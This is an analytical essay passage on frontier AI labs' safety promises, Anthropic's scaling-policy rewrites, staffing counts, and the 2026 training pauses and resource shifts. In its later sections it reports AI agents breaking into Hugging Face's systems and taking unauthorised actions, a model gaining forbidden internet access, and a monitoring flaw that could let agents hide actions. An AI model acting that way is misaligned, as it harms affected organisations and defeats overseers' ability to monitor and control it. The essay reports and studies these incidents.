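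Anthropic revised the policy again on May 14, days before the release, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that people seeking weapons advice were more likely to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards than to steal it. That may be right, but the company had again decided how strict its standard would be shortly before having to meet it.

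Anthropic did apply the rest of the standard, before it was sure that Opus 4 needed it. The protections included separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and blocked dangerous ones. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes that these defences would have been weaker without something like it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that the defences needed cooperation from people all over the company, many of whom had other priorities, and that a public goal backed by the leadership made them cooperate. Karnofsky is an insider who helped to run the policy, but he is more credible because he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

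### A short delay for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Three months before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic delayed a model on a weaker suspicion. In mid-February 2025, senior members of Amodei's safety team messaged him because they were concerned that, without the right safeguards, people could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help create biological weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). The model was days from release, and competitors were hurrying to release their own.

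Amodei was also completing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests, according to Infobae's account of the Bloomberg story. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision to wait "painful".

The policy probably helped, because it specified what Anthropic should test for and what to do if the result was bad. The company could weaken the model or postpone its release if the required protections were not ready. Nobody had to argue from first principles, in a week of commercial pressure, that a warning about weapons justified a delay. Senior staff also had a specific concern, that this model might be dangerous, which they could check with a few days of work.

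The delay was a small sacrifice, though. It lasted about a week and ended when the tests produced the results the company wanted. We can't tell from this case what Anthropic would have done if the results had been alarming and the remedy had taken a year.

Amodei describes a more expensive delay that no published policy required. He says Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back because it might start an arms race. In an interview reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he called the choice "very commercially expensive". This is his own account, given more than three years later. If it is accurate, Anthropic gave up a large head start because its leaders were worried, and OpenAI's launch cancelled much of the benefit of the delay.

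### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Much of the stronger protection that the old policy required of Anthropic is now only a recommendation for the industry.

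Anthropic's main stated reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. As in the earlier example of a leader who refused to slow down alone, this conclusion depends on how far the careful lab would fall behind and how much more dangerous its rivals are. Anthropic estimated neither in its announcement, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

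Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in the announcement. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, so that it could use the results to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower studies did not show that the risk was high. The American government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. The highest levels might also require protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND thinks no company can currently achieve alone.

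Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old pledge had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to prepare the required protections by then without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore do the company great damage, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that it hadn't. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

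Anthropic made one of those decisions two weeks before the rewrite, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a higher one, at which AI would have to double the pace of AI progress.

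Karnofsky's account supports having outsiders interpret the tests at least as strongly, since a company may be tempted to misread a result that could cost it billions. Version 3.0 requires outside review of some risk reports, but only in narrow circumstances, and Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet meet them. It was running trials of such reviews in the meantime.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to prefer it, with reservations. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and pause, keep the pledge and use the exception, or drop the pledge and explain why. The second would have tempted the company to argue that it added little to the danger even when that wasn't true. They preferred the third, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

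They also argue that the change gave up the scrutiny, and perhaps regulation, that breaking a public pledge would have brought, and the credible sign of serious danger that a real pause would have given. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. Karnofsky replies that while the evidence remains ambiguous, a lone pause would mostly look like a false alarm. The disagreement depends on how outsiders would react to an event that had not happened, so neither side had much evidence.

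Williams and Freund have a stronger point about regulation. If a company can't be careful unless its competitors are too, as Anthropic argues, then Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone, and they thought it wasn't doing enough. They also worried that other labs would copy the weaker promises without the new reports meant to compensate for them.

ArcaMax reported that the rewrite appeared on the day the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to let the military use its models. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, had announced his departure earlier that month. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the threat is very unlikely to have prompted it. He says he was correcting design flaws, not responding to a new judgement about the danger or a sudden loss of hope in regulation. By his account, Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise even though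 its leaders were as worried as before.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require a pause.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 keeps some conditional promises about delay. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

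The second promise is the most fragile, because a single careless competitor cancels it. If four competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41 percent of the time.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default has also changed. It used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if a rival was careless. It now starts with weaker ones and raises them if its rivals are careful or far behind. When Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, it can now proceed, whereas the old rule favoured caution. Labs often know little about one another's unreleased models, so this change could matter more than the exact wording of the conditions.

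Ten months earlier, OpenAI had adopted a rule about rivals in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests its models for abilities that could cause severe harm and what protection those abilities require. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the rule included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.

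Requiring an announcement makes this clause better than a secret relaxation, because others can object. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a careless rival has created a 10 percent chance of disaster, and each of five other labs would add one percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each lab can truthfully call its addition small, but together they raise the risk from 10 percent to about 15 percent. The last condition sets no fixed minimum for safeguards. If it requires only that OpenAI be more careful than the careless rival, OpenAI could relax a great deal and still comply.

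In the model by Han and colleagues, a conditionally safe developer copies its rival's last move, whether that was safe or unsafe. OpenAI's clause lets it reduce its safeguards when a rival does, while Anthropic's promise commits it to match a rival's better safeguards if that takes few resources. Under these rules, a lab's precautions can rise or fall simply because a competitor's did, even if its leaders' beliefs about extinction stay the same.

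### How many people work on safety

The number of safety staff may be easier to compare with spending than promises about pauses are. In March 2026 Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, counted 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. According to Mint, a Bloomberg columnist commissioned the count after the labs declined to provide figures.

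Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It interpreted safety broadly, from giving models human values to protecting users' mental health, and it included people with vague titles, temporary fellows and outsiders who report flaws for a reward. The count could therefore be too high in some places, but it could also be too low because employees may not describe their work in public.

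OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said the figure of 119 attributed to it "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of every key team's work. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

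Even if the true number were twice as high, safety staff would make up only about 7 percent of employees. Their share of researchers would be larger, because the total includes people who sell products and run offices. According to the column, about a dozen people, in a company of some 4,000, did most of the protein research that won Google DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. A small team can achieve a lot if it has enough computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked.

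One count can't show whether the number of safety staff has risen. The 373 counted in 2026 aren't comparable to the roughly 25 members of the Superalignment team in 2024, because the earlier figure is for one team working on one problem, while the later one covers four companies and almost anything called safety. To measure a trend, Glass.ai or someone else would have to repeat the same search at the same companies and check whether employees had merely changed job titles.

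### What makes a promise bind

A promise is more likely to bind a lab if its text is public and precise, if outsiders can check whether the lab has kept it, and if the lab would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. All the promises in this table were public, but few met any of the other conditions.

| Promise | How precise it was | Who could check it | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
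| OpenAI, 2018: help a careful rival | A typical trigger, but no test of who counts as careful | OpenAI | Missing from the new principles, still on the website |
| OpenAI, 2023: 20 percent of computing power | A fixed amount with no schedule | OpenAI's own staff | Team disbanded in 2024 |
| Anthropic, 2023: define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | Precise | Any reader of the policy | Dropped in March 2025 |
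| Anthropic, 2023: protect ASL-3 models | Fairly precise, but revised shortly before use | Mostly Anthropic, though outsiders could try to defeat some safeguards | In use since May 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause without adequate safeguards | Precise for ASL-3, vague above it | Mostly Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |

Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 was the easiest to check, and a journalist noticed when the company failed to keep it. The only obvious penalty was a critical article, and outside checks do little by themselves if companies face few consequences for failing them.

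A lab can get out of a safety promise by breaking it secretly or rewriting it openly, so the costs of both matter. Suppose a lab that secretly breaks a promise has a 50 percent chance of being caught, and would lose $2 billion if it were. Its expected loss is $1 billion. Rewriting the promise openly would cost it $300 million through bad publicity. This lab would accept a week's delay that costs $100 million, but it would rewrite the promise to avoid a year's pause that costs $10 billion. Certain detection would double the expected cost of cheating but change neither decision, because the lab could still rewrite the promise for $300 million.

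The numbers are invented, but Anthropic's choices fit the pattern fairly well. It delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a few days and applied the ASL-3 protections, which it says it could do at "reasonable costs". It dropped the general promise to pause when its leaders thought the next thresholds might be two years away or less. Writing a definition of ASL-4 would have taken little work, but a serious definition would have committed the company to protections it did not think it could achieve.

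An expensive promise would bind a lab only if it were harder to revise. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold itself accountable. Anthropic does not have to publish a change before the day it takes effect. A six-month waiting period would give employees, customers and governments time to respond, and would stop the company from changing a rule just before it had to follow it.

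The Trust was slow to acquire its powers. It was supposed to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website still listed only four directors, as Obsolete noted. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. These powers improve oversight, but they do not let the Trust veto a change to the policy.

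Employees can also act as a check on labs, since they often learn first that a lab has broken a promise. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was correcting its paperwork. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy bars agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly, and lets employees report suspected violations anonymously.

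Karnofsky objects to the aim of binding a lab to its safety promises. Because AI changes quickly, he argues, a company may be stuck with a measure that no longer helps, while its staff follow the letter of the rule and come to resent safety work. He thinks ambitious but achievable goals do more good, because a company's leaders will be embarrassed if they miss them. He compares such goals to trying to beat a personal record, which makes most people run faster than trying to beat the world record would.

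His objection is persuasive for detailed technical measures chosen years in advance, but less so for promises about effort, which stay useful when the technology changes. Version 3.0 already requires Anthropic to publish a list of safety goals, and by April 2026 the company had reported meeting two of them. One was to launch a set of ambitious security projects, which gives little indication of how much the company would spend on them. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could also promise minimum staffing or investment for those goals.

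Legislators have begun to make some commitments compulsory. California, New York and the European Union have moved to require labs to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under European law separately from its voluntary policy. But labs that must publish a plan can still choose much of what goes in it. Karnofsky, who follows these laws closely, did not think any government had come close to requiring a pause or specific, ambitious protections. A minimum for safety staff or spending would be simpler to write into law, but an inspector would need the figures that the labs refused to give the Bloomberg columnist.

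## July to December 2026: incidents, pauses and a shift of resources

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a few of the kinds of figures they had withheld from the Bloomberg columnist earlier that year. Both companies delayed some training and moved staff, and OpenAI gave more of its computing power to safety.

The labs shifted resources during a series of security incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reviewed its agents' earlier activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Axios reported that Anthropic's Claude also took unauthorised actions. The shift in resources is easier to establish than its cause, which may have been the incidents or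 a new belief about the danger.

### OpenAI's August slowdown

On August 7 OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra, its most capable model, which it had not yet released. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the drop. For every 100 chips that had been assigned to Astra-class models, about 50 moved to other models and about 9 became free for anything else. The restriction mostly changed which models OpenAI worked on, and had much less effect on the total computing power its models received. Some of the work on the other models may have been safety research.

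On August 18 OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI secured its research environments and extended its monitoring during the pause, and quotes the company saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

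The monitoring may delay work more than the pause did. Constantin (2026) reported the next day, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that it adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If a lab has a fixed supply of chips, monitored work that used to take ten months now takes twelve. Over a year, full monitoring would therefore delay that work by about two months, compared with two weeks for the pause, and the slowdown lasts as long as the monitoring does. Labs add chips all the time, so the real delay is probably smaller, but monitoring still uses computing power that could go to other work.

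### The September pause and its end

OpenAI's second pause was shorter but covered more. It began on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. A spokesperson said training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

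OpenAI ended that pause on October 1, after 11 days, when it restarted reinforcement learning and went back to using its most capable models internally, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce this until October 23, so for just over three weeks, anyone who relied on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in effect.

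OpenAI seems to have used the time for safety work. It says it set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, fixed the flaws they found, and cut training off from the internet. On October 22 two organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, The Straits Times reported.

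At the end of November, OpenAI cited its suspension of training and evaluation as a safety decision that set it back competitively. It had made the decision without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The suspension probably did slow OpenAI, since 11 days without its best models would slow any lab that uses them for research. But the setback was limited, as Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said during the pause that the company would not take itself far off the frontier.

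OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited this as an example of the company's restraint. But customers soon got another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, which thezvi's *AI #192* lists among the October upgrades.

The November statement describes changes that could last longer than either pause. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases but doesn't say by how much. If every model passes review quickly, the delay would be very small.

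### Five to ten percent of the computing power

Chen said in an interview with MIT Technology Review on September 30 that OpenAI had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI had promised future computing power in 2023, but Chen was describing a transfer it had already made. He also said that OpenAI now monitored all its training runs, whereas before it had monitored only the models in use.

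The words "including monitoring" matter because monitoring alone could account for everything that Chen described, leaving nothing for research on how to make models trustworthy. If monitoring uses 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, then covering work that uses a quarter of a company's computing power would take another 5 percent of the total, and covering work that uses half would take 10 percent. The summary doesn't show how OpenAI divided the computing power, so this is only a possibility. But more computing power for monitoring would not make up for a shortage in the Superalignment team's kind of research, because monitoring catches models that are misbehaving now, and that team was meant to prepare for much cleverer ones.

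Chen's figure also measures the change in safety's share of OpenAI's computing power, not the total share. If OpenAI had been giving safety 2 percent, it would now be giving 7 to 12 percent, and a starting share of 10 percent would have become 15 to 20 percent. Growth in computing power can soon make up for what training lost. If a lab moves 10 percent of its computing power to safety and its total supply doubles every year, the remaining 90 percent will be as large as the original supply after about eight weeks.

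OpenAI may have moved people on a larger scale. News.at's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt* relays a report in the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag that OpenAI took a quarter of its engineers off other projects to close security gaps. If that is right, it is probably the largest transfer of staff by any lab in these months. But the claim rests on one newspaper's report, and closing security gaps sounds like an emergency job, after which many of the engineers would return to their earlier work.

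OpenAI lost safety staff in the same period. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, in October it fired three safety researchers, and David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, resigned in protest. Four people are few compared with a quarter of the engineers, but newly transferred engineers can't easily replace specialists.

### Anthropic moves engineers, then researchers

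Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI announced its August pause. By the end of the month, Anthropic had paused some training and moved the roughly 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams.

In a September 17 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20. The post also gives a separate figure of 12 percent for AI-driven research, and at least one news report conflated the two.

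The 6 percent can't be compared with Chen's 5 to 10 percent, because Anthropic was estimating a level and Chen was describing a change. Anthropic's figure also excludes computing power used to serve customers. If that were half of the company's total, safety would receive about 3 percent of the total. The estimate covers one week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety work. But the week came before the company's staff transfers, so the estimate would be a useful baseline if Anthropic repeated it using the same method.

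Anthropic next transferred people from the work that makes models more capable. By November 30, when Amodei published the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", dozens of technical employees had moved to alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur.

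Moving a capability researcher to safety work changes the balance between speed and safety more than hiring a new safety researcher does. For example, a hypothetical lab with 100 capability researchers and 20 safety researchers has a ratio of five to one. If it hires ten more safety researchers, the ratio falls to 3.3 to one. If it transfers ten capability researchers instead, the ratio falls to three to one, and capability research also slows. Anthropic mostly gave up new product features in its summer transfer, while in the autumn one it probably gave up some progress on its next model.

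Together the two transfers involve well over 250 people. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, so the number appears to have roughly tripled. The real increase must be smaller, because Anthropic said Glass.ai's count was far too low and because some of the 150 engineers went to teams that mostly keep the product running. Much of the new work is also ordinary computer security. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make them harder to steal. Preventing theft counts as safety investment because a thief could remove a dangerous model's safeguards, but it would not correct a model that has harmful aims of its own.

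### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's largest announced delay is to the pretraining of its next model. The company moved the start from November to January 2027, at least six weeks later than planned, and will postpone it again if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller-scale internal research continues.

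Anthropic had made this decision well before Amodei's essay. In its share prospectus, filed on October 26, Anthropic said it had recently delayed pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft, as the blog Tech Trenches pointed out. The essay gives better alignment as a second purpose. The prospectus lists the delay among the risks to investors, with a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The passages quoted on the blog include no figure for safety spending, so they can't show what share of its money Anthropic spends on safety.

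Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and stopped all its work for six weeks, it would lose nearly half that lead. But only one stage of one model has stopped, and Lifland estimated that such a delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only a few days.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, WSOC-TV reported. The rise is weak evidence about the cost of the delay, because investors could have read about it in the prospectus a month earlier and, as Tech Trenches noted, funds that follow a large share index had to buy the stock that day.

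Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work after clearing it for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

The effect of the wait depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 48 days later. If models that advance the frontier finished training at the same interval, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capability research for a little under a third of its time as the newest model. A 60-day wait would keep it out for all of that time, because its successor would be ready first. In either case, researchers could keep using the previous model. They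 could also describe a borderline project as safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work.

Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It has also delayed a model before. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic gave up more through that delay than through anything it announced in November, although the delay attracted less attention.

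### What did not slow

Shortly before Amodei's essay, METR reported on Anthropic's progress after its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff at the company's invitation. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from the help of AI itself, WSOC-TV reported.

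At that pace a delay achieves less. Suppose a lab makes 52 units of progress in one year, one for each week. The next year it works twice as fast but stops everything for six weeks, and it still makes 92 units, 77 percent more than the year before. Safety work would also have to become 77 percent more productive just to keep the same ratio to capability research. The METR estimate covers tasks with clear goals, and models may be improving more slowly at vaguer ones. It shows how much progress Anthropic's transfers of researchers would have to offset, but not whether the transfers have slowed the company, because the year it describes was largely over before they happened.

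As Shah argued, AI need not help capability research more than safety research, but an early sign suggests that it might. According to thezvi's *AI #194*, GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If later models have the same weakness, capability research will advance faster than safety research even at a lab that gives both the same amount of AI help, and the lab would have to keep moving resources to safety to maintain the balance between them.

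In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. The same day, according to Constantin, the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. A lab whose agents do this much work can move some of its human researchers to safety and lose less capability research than the headcount suggests.

Spending on infrastructure also continued. In October Anthropic arranged $63 billion of debt to pay for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and in November its sale of shares raised $81 billion. Both sums partly support safety research, which also needs chips. But if safety research kept its 6 percent share from July, about 94 percent of any new computing power for research would go to other work.

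### Google, Meta and xAI

Google announced models faster than either company. It brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, and said that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. According to thezvi, another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, looked like a large leap over a model only two weeks older. He also complained that Google announces its models weeks before most people can use them, so the number of announcements exaggerates how quickly the models reached the public, though probably not how quickly Google was developing them.

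Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had called for slower development by the end of September, according to Newsroom America. Neither call came with a published shift of resources like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The latest figures for the two labs come from Glass.ai's count in March, before the incidents. Either lab may have moved people or computing power to safety without announcing it.

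Glass.ai did not count Meta's safety staff. PYMNTS described Meta as speeding up when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, but a company can speed up while spending more on safety, as Anthropic did that year. Without figures from before and after the summer, outsiders can't tell whether safety investment at Google, Meta or xAI rose or fell.

### Who checked, and which shifts will last

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argued that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September.

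Even with full access, the assessors may not determine how much OpenAI invests in safety. Apollo is to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Those findings would matter more than a budget figure, but they would not confirm that 5 to 10 percent of the computing power was moved, or that it stayed where it was put. METR's work at Anthropic leaves a similar gap, because its estimate from the company's internal data was of the speed of capability research.

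The table lists the shifts in the order they began or became public. "None reported" means the named sources mention no outside check of that shift.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Form | Size | Who says so | Outside check | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI | Computing power | 59 percent fewer chips for Astra-class models, most of them moved to other models | Constantin | None reported | Unclear; OpenAI has since released Astra |
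| August | OpenAI | Delay | Two weeks of some training; largest run held until August 28 | OpenAI | None reported | Ended |
| August | OpenAI | Computing power | About 20 percent extra for monitored work | Constantin | METR and Redwood found gaps in monitoring, not a check of the cost | Continuing |
| August | Anthropic | Staff | About 150 product engineers | Axios | None reported | No return date known |
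| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Delay | 11 days for its most capable models | OpenAI, in The Tribune | None reported | Ended |
| Late September | OpenAI | Staff | A quarter of its engineers | Welt am Sonntag, in News.at | None reported | Unclear |
| By September 30 | OpenAI | Computing power | 5 to 10 percent of the total | Chen, in Newsroom America | None reported | No end date known |
| From September | OpenAI | Delay | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | None reported | Still held back on November 18 |
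| By October 26 | Anthropic | Delay | At least six weeks of pretraining | Amodei and the prospectus | None reported | Until January or later |
| Autumn | Anthropic | Staff | Dozens moved, more than 100 moving | Amodei, in Mathur | None reported | No return date known |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Delay | 14 days before a new model helps with capability research | Amodei, in Mathur | None reported | Trial |
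| November 30 | Anthropic | Delay | General release of new frontier models | Freedom Bunker | None reported | Until misuse detection improves |

The training pauses were all meant to be temporary. Both of OpenAI's are over, and the length of Anthropic's pretraining delay depends on the company's own judgement in January. The holds on GPT-6.1 Astra and on Anthropic's new models will presumably end when each company is satisfied with its safeguards. Any of these delays could still do lasting good if the lab used the time to fix something, as OpenAI says it did in September.

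Monitoring is more likely to last because OpenAI has built it into the way it trains and uses its models, and ending it would mean choosing to stop watching systems that have already caused trouble. Its cost also rises with the amount of work it covers, so spending on monitoring can keep pace with a growing lab, unlike a fixed grant of computing power. If OpenAI finds a cheaper method, spending on monitoring could fall without any loss of safety.

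The staff transfers could become permanent or be reversed. Anthropic's product engineers may have to return when customers start to miss the features that their old teams stopped developing. If the next model goes ahead, the researchers who came from pretraining will face pressure to return sooner, in January, when their former colleagues will need them most.

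## Does a change of belief explain the change of spending?

Whether the engineers and computing power stay in safety work may depend on why the labs moved them there. Most of the labs' leaders had said they feared AI years before the move, and several had said so before they ran a lab. This weakens the simplest explanation, which is that the leaders came to fear AI.

### What the leaders said, and when

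Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by warning that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power, and that people should prepare for it carefully to avert disaster. Two years later he founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, who still runs it. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

OpenAI's founders were just as blunt before they announced the lab in December 2015. Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

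Amodei went into AI for its medical promise. Big Technology (2025) reported that his father died in 2006 of an illness that killed about half the people who had it, and that within four years a breakthrough made it 95 percent curable. Amodei recalls that he later worried about AI's risks, had no easy answers to them, and faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He stayed, and in 2021 he and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

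Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, changed his mind much later and more abruptly. When he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, he told the New York Times he no longer thought that AI cleverer than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Later that month the Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it. In March, Musk had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he had registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

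At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would prefer slower progress, so that society had time to adapt. Amodei, appearing with him, said he would like more time too, but that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace. The next week Amodei published an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", in which he wrote that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, pointed out that Amodei had voiced all these concerns for years, although some of the language was now starker and some of the timelines were shorter.

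The warnings became more frequent in the autumn. On September 6, OpenAI's Pachocki published "An Alien Mind", in which he expected the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as the last ones if development stayed on its current path. The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* quotes him as calling this "a time that calls for extreme caution". Amodei published his first essay on pacing six days later. On September 14, Altman said AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if power became concentrated in one person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. In a post on November 30, he called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more", he wrote in the post, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises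 AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

A fear that Altman expressed in 2015 can't by itself explain why his company moved resources in August 2026 and not in 2020. It may still have mattered, because a leader who already fears losing control of AI may treat a break-in by AI agents as a warning, where another would see an ordinary security failure.

### Did the danger come to seem nearer?

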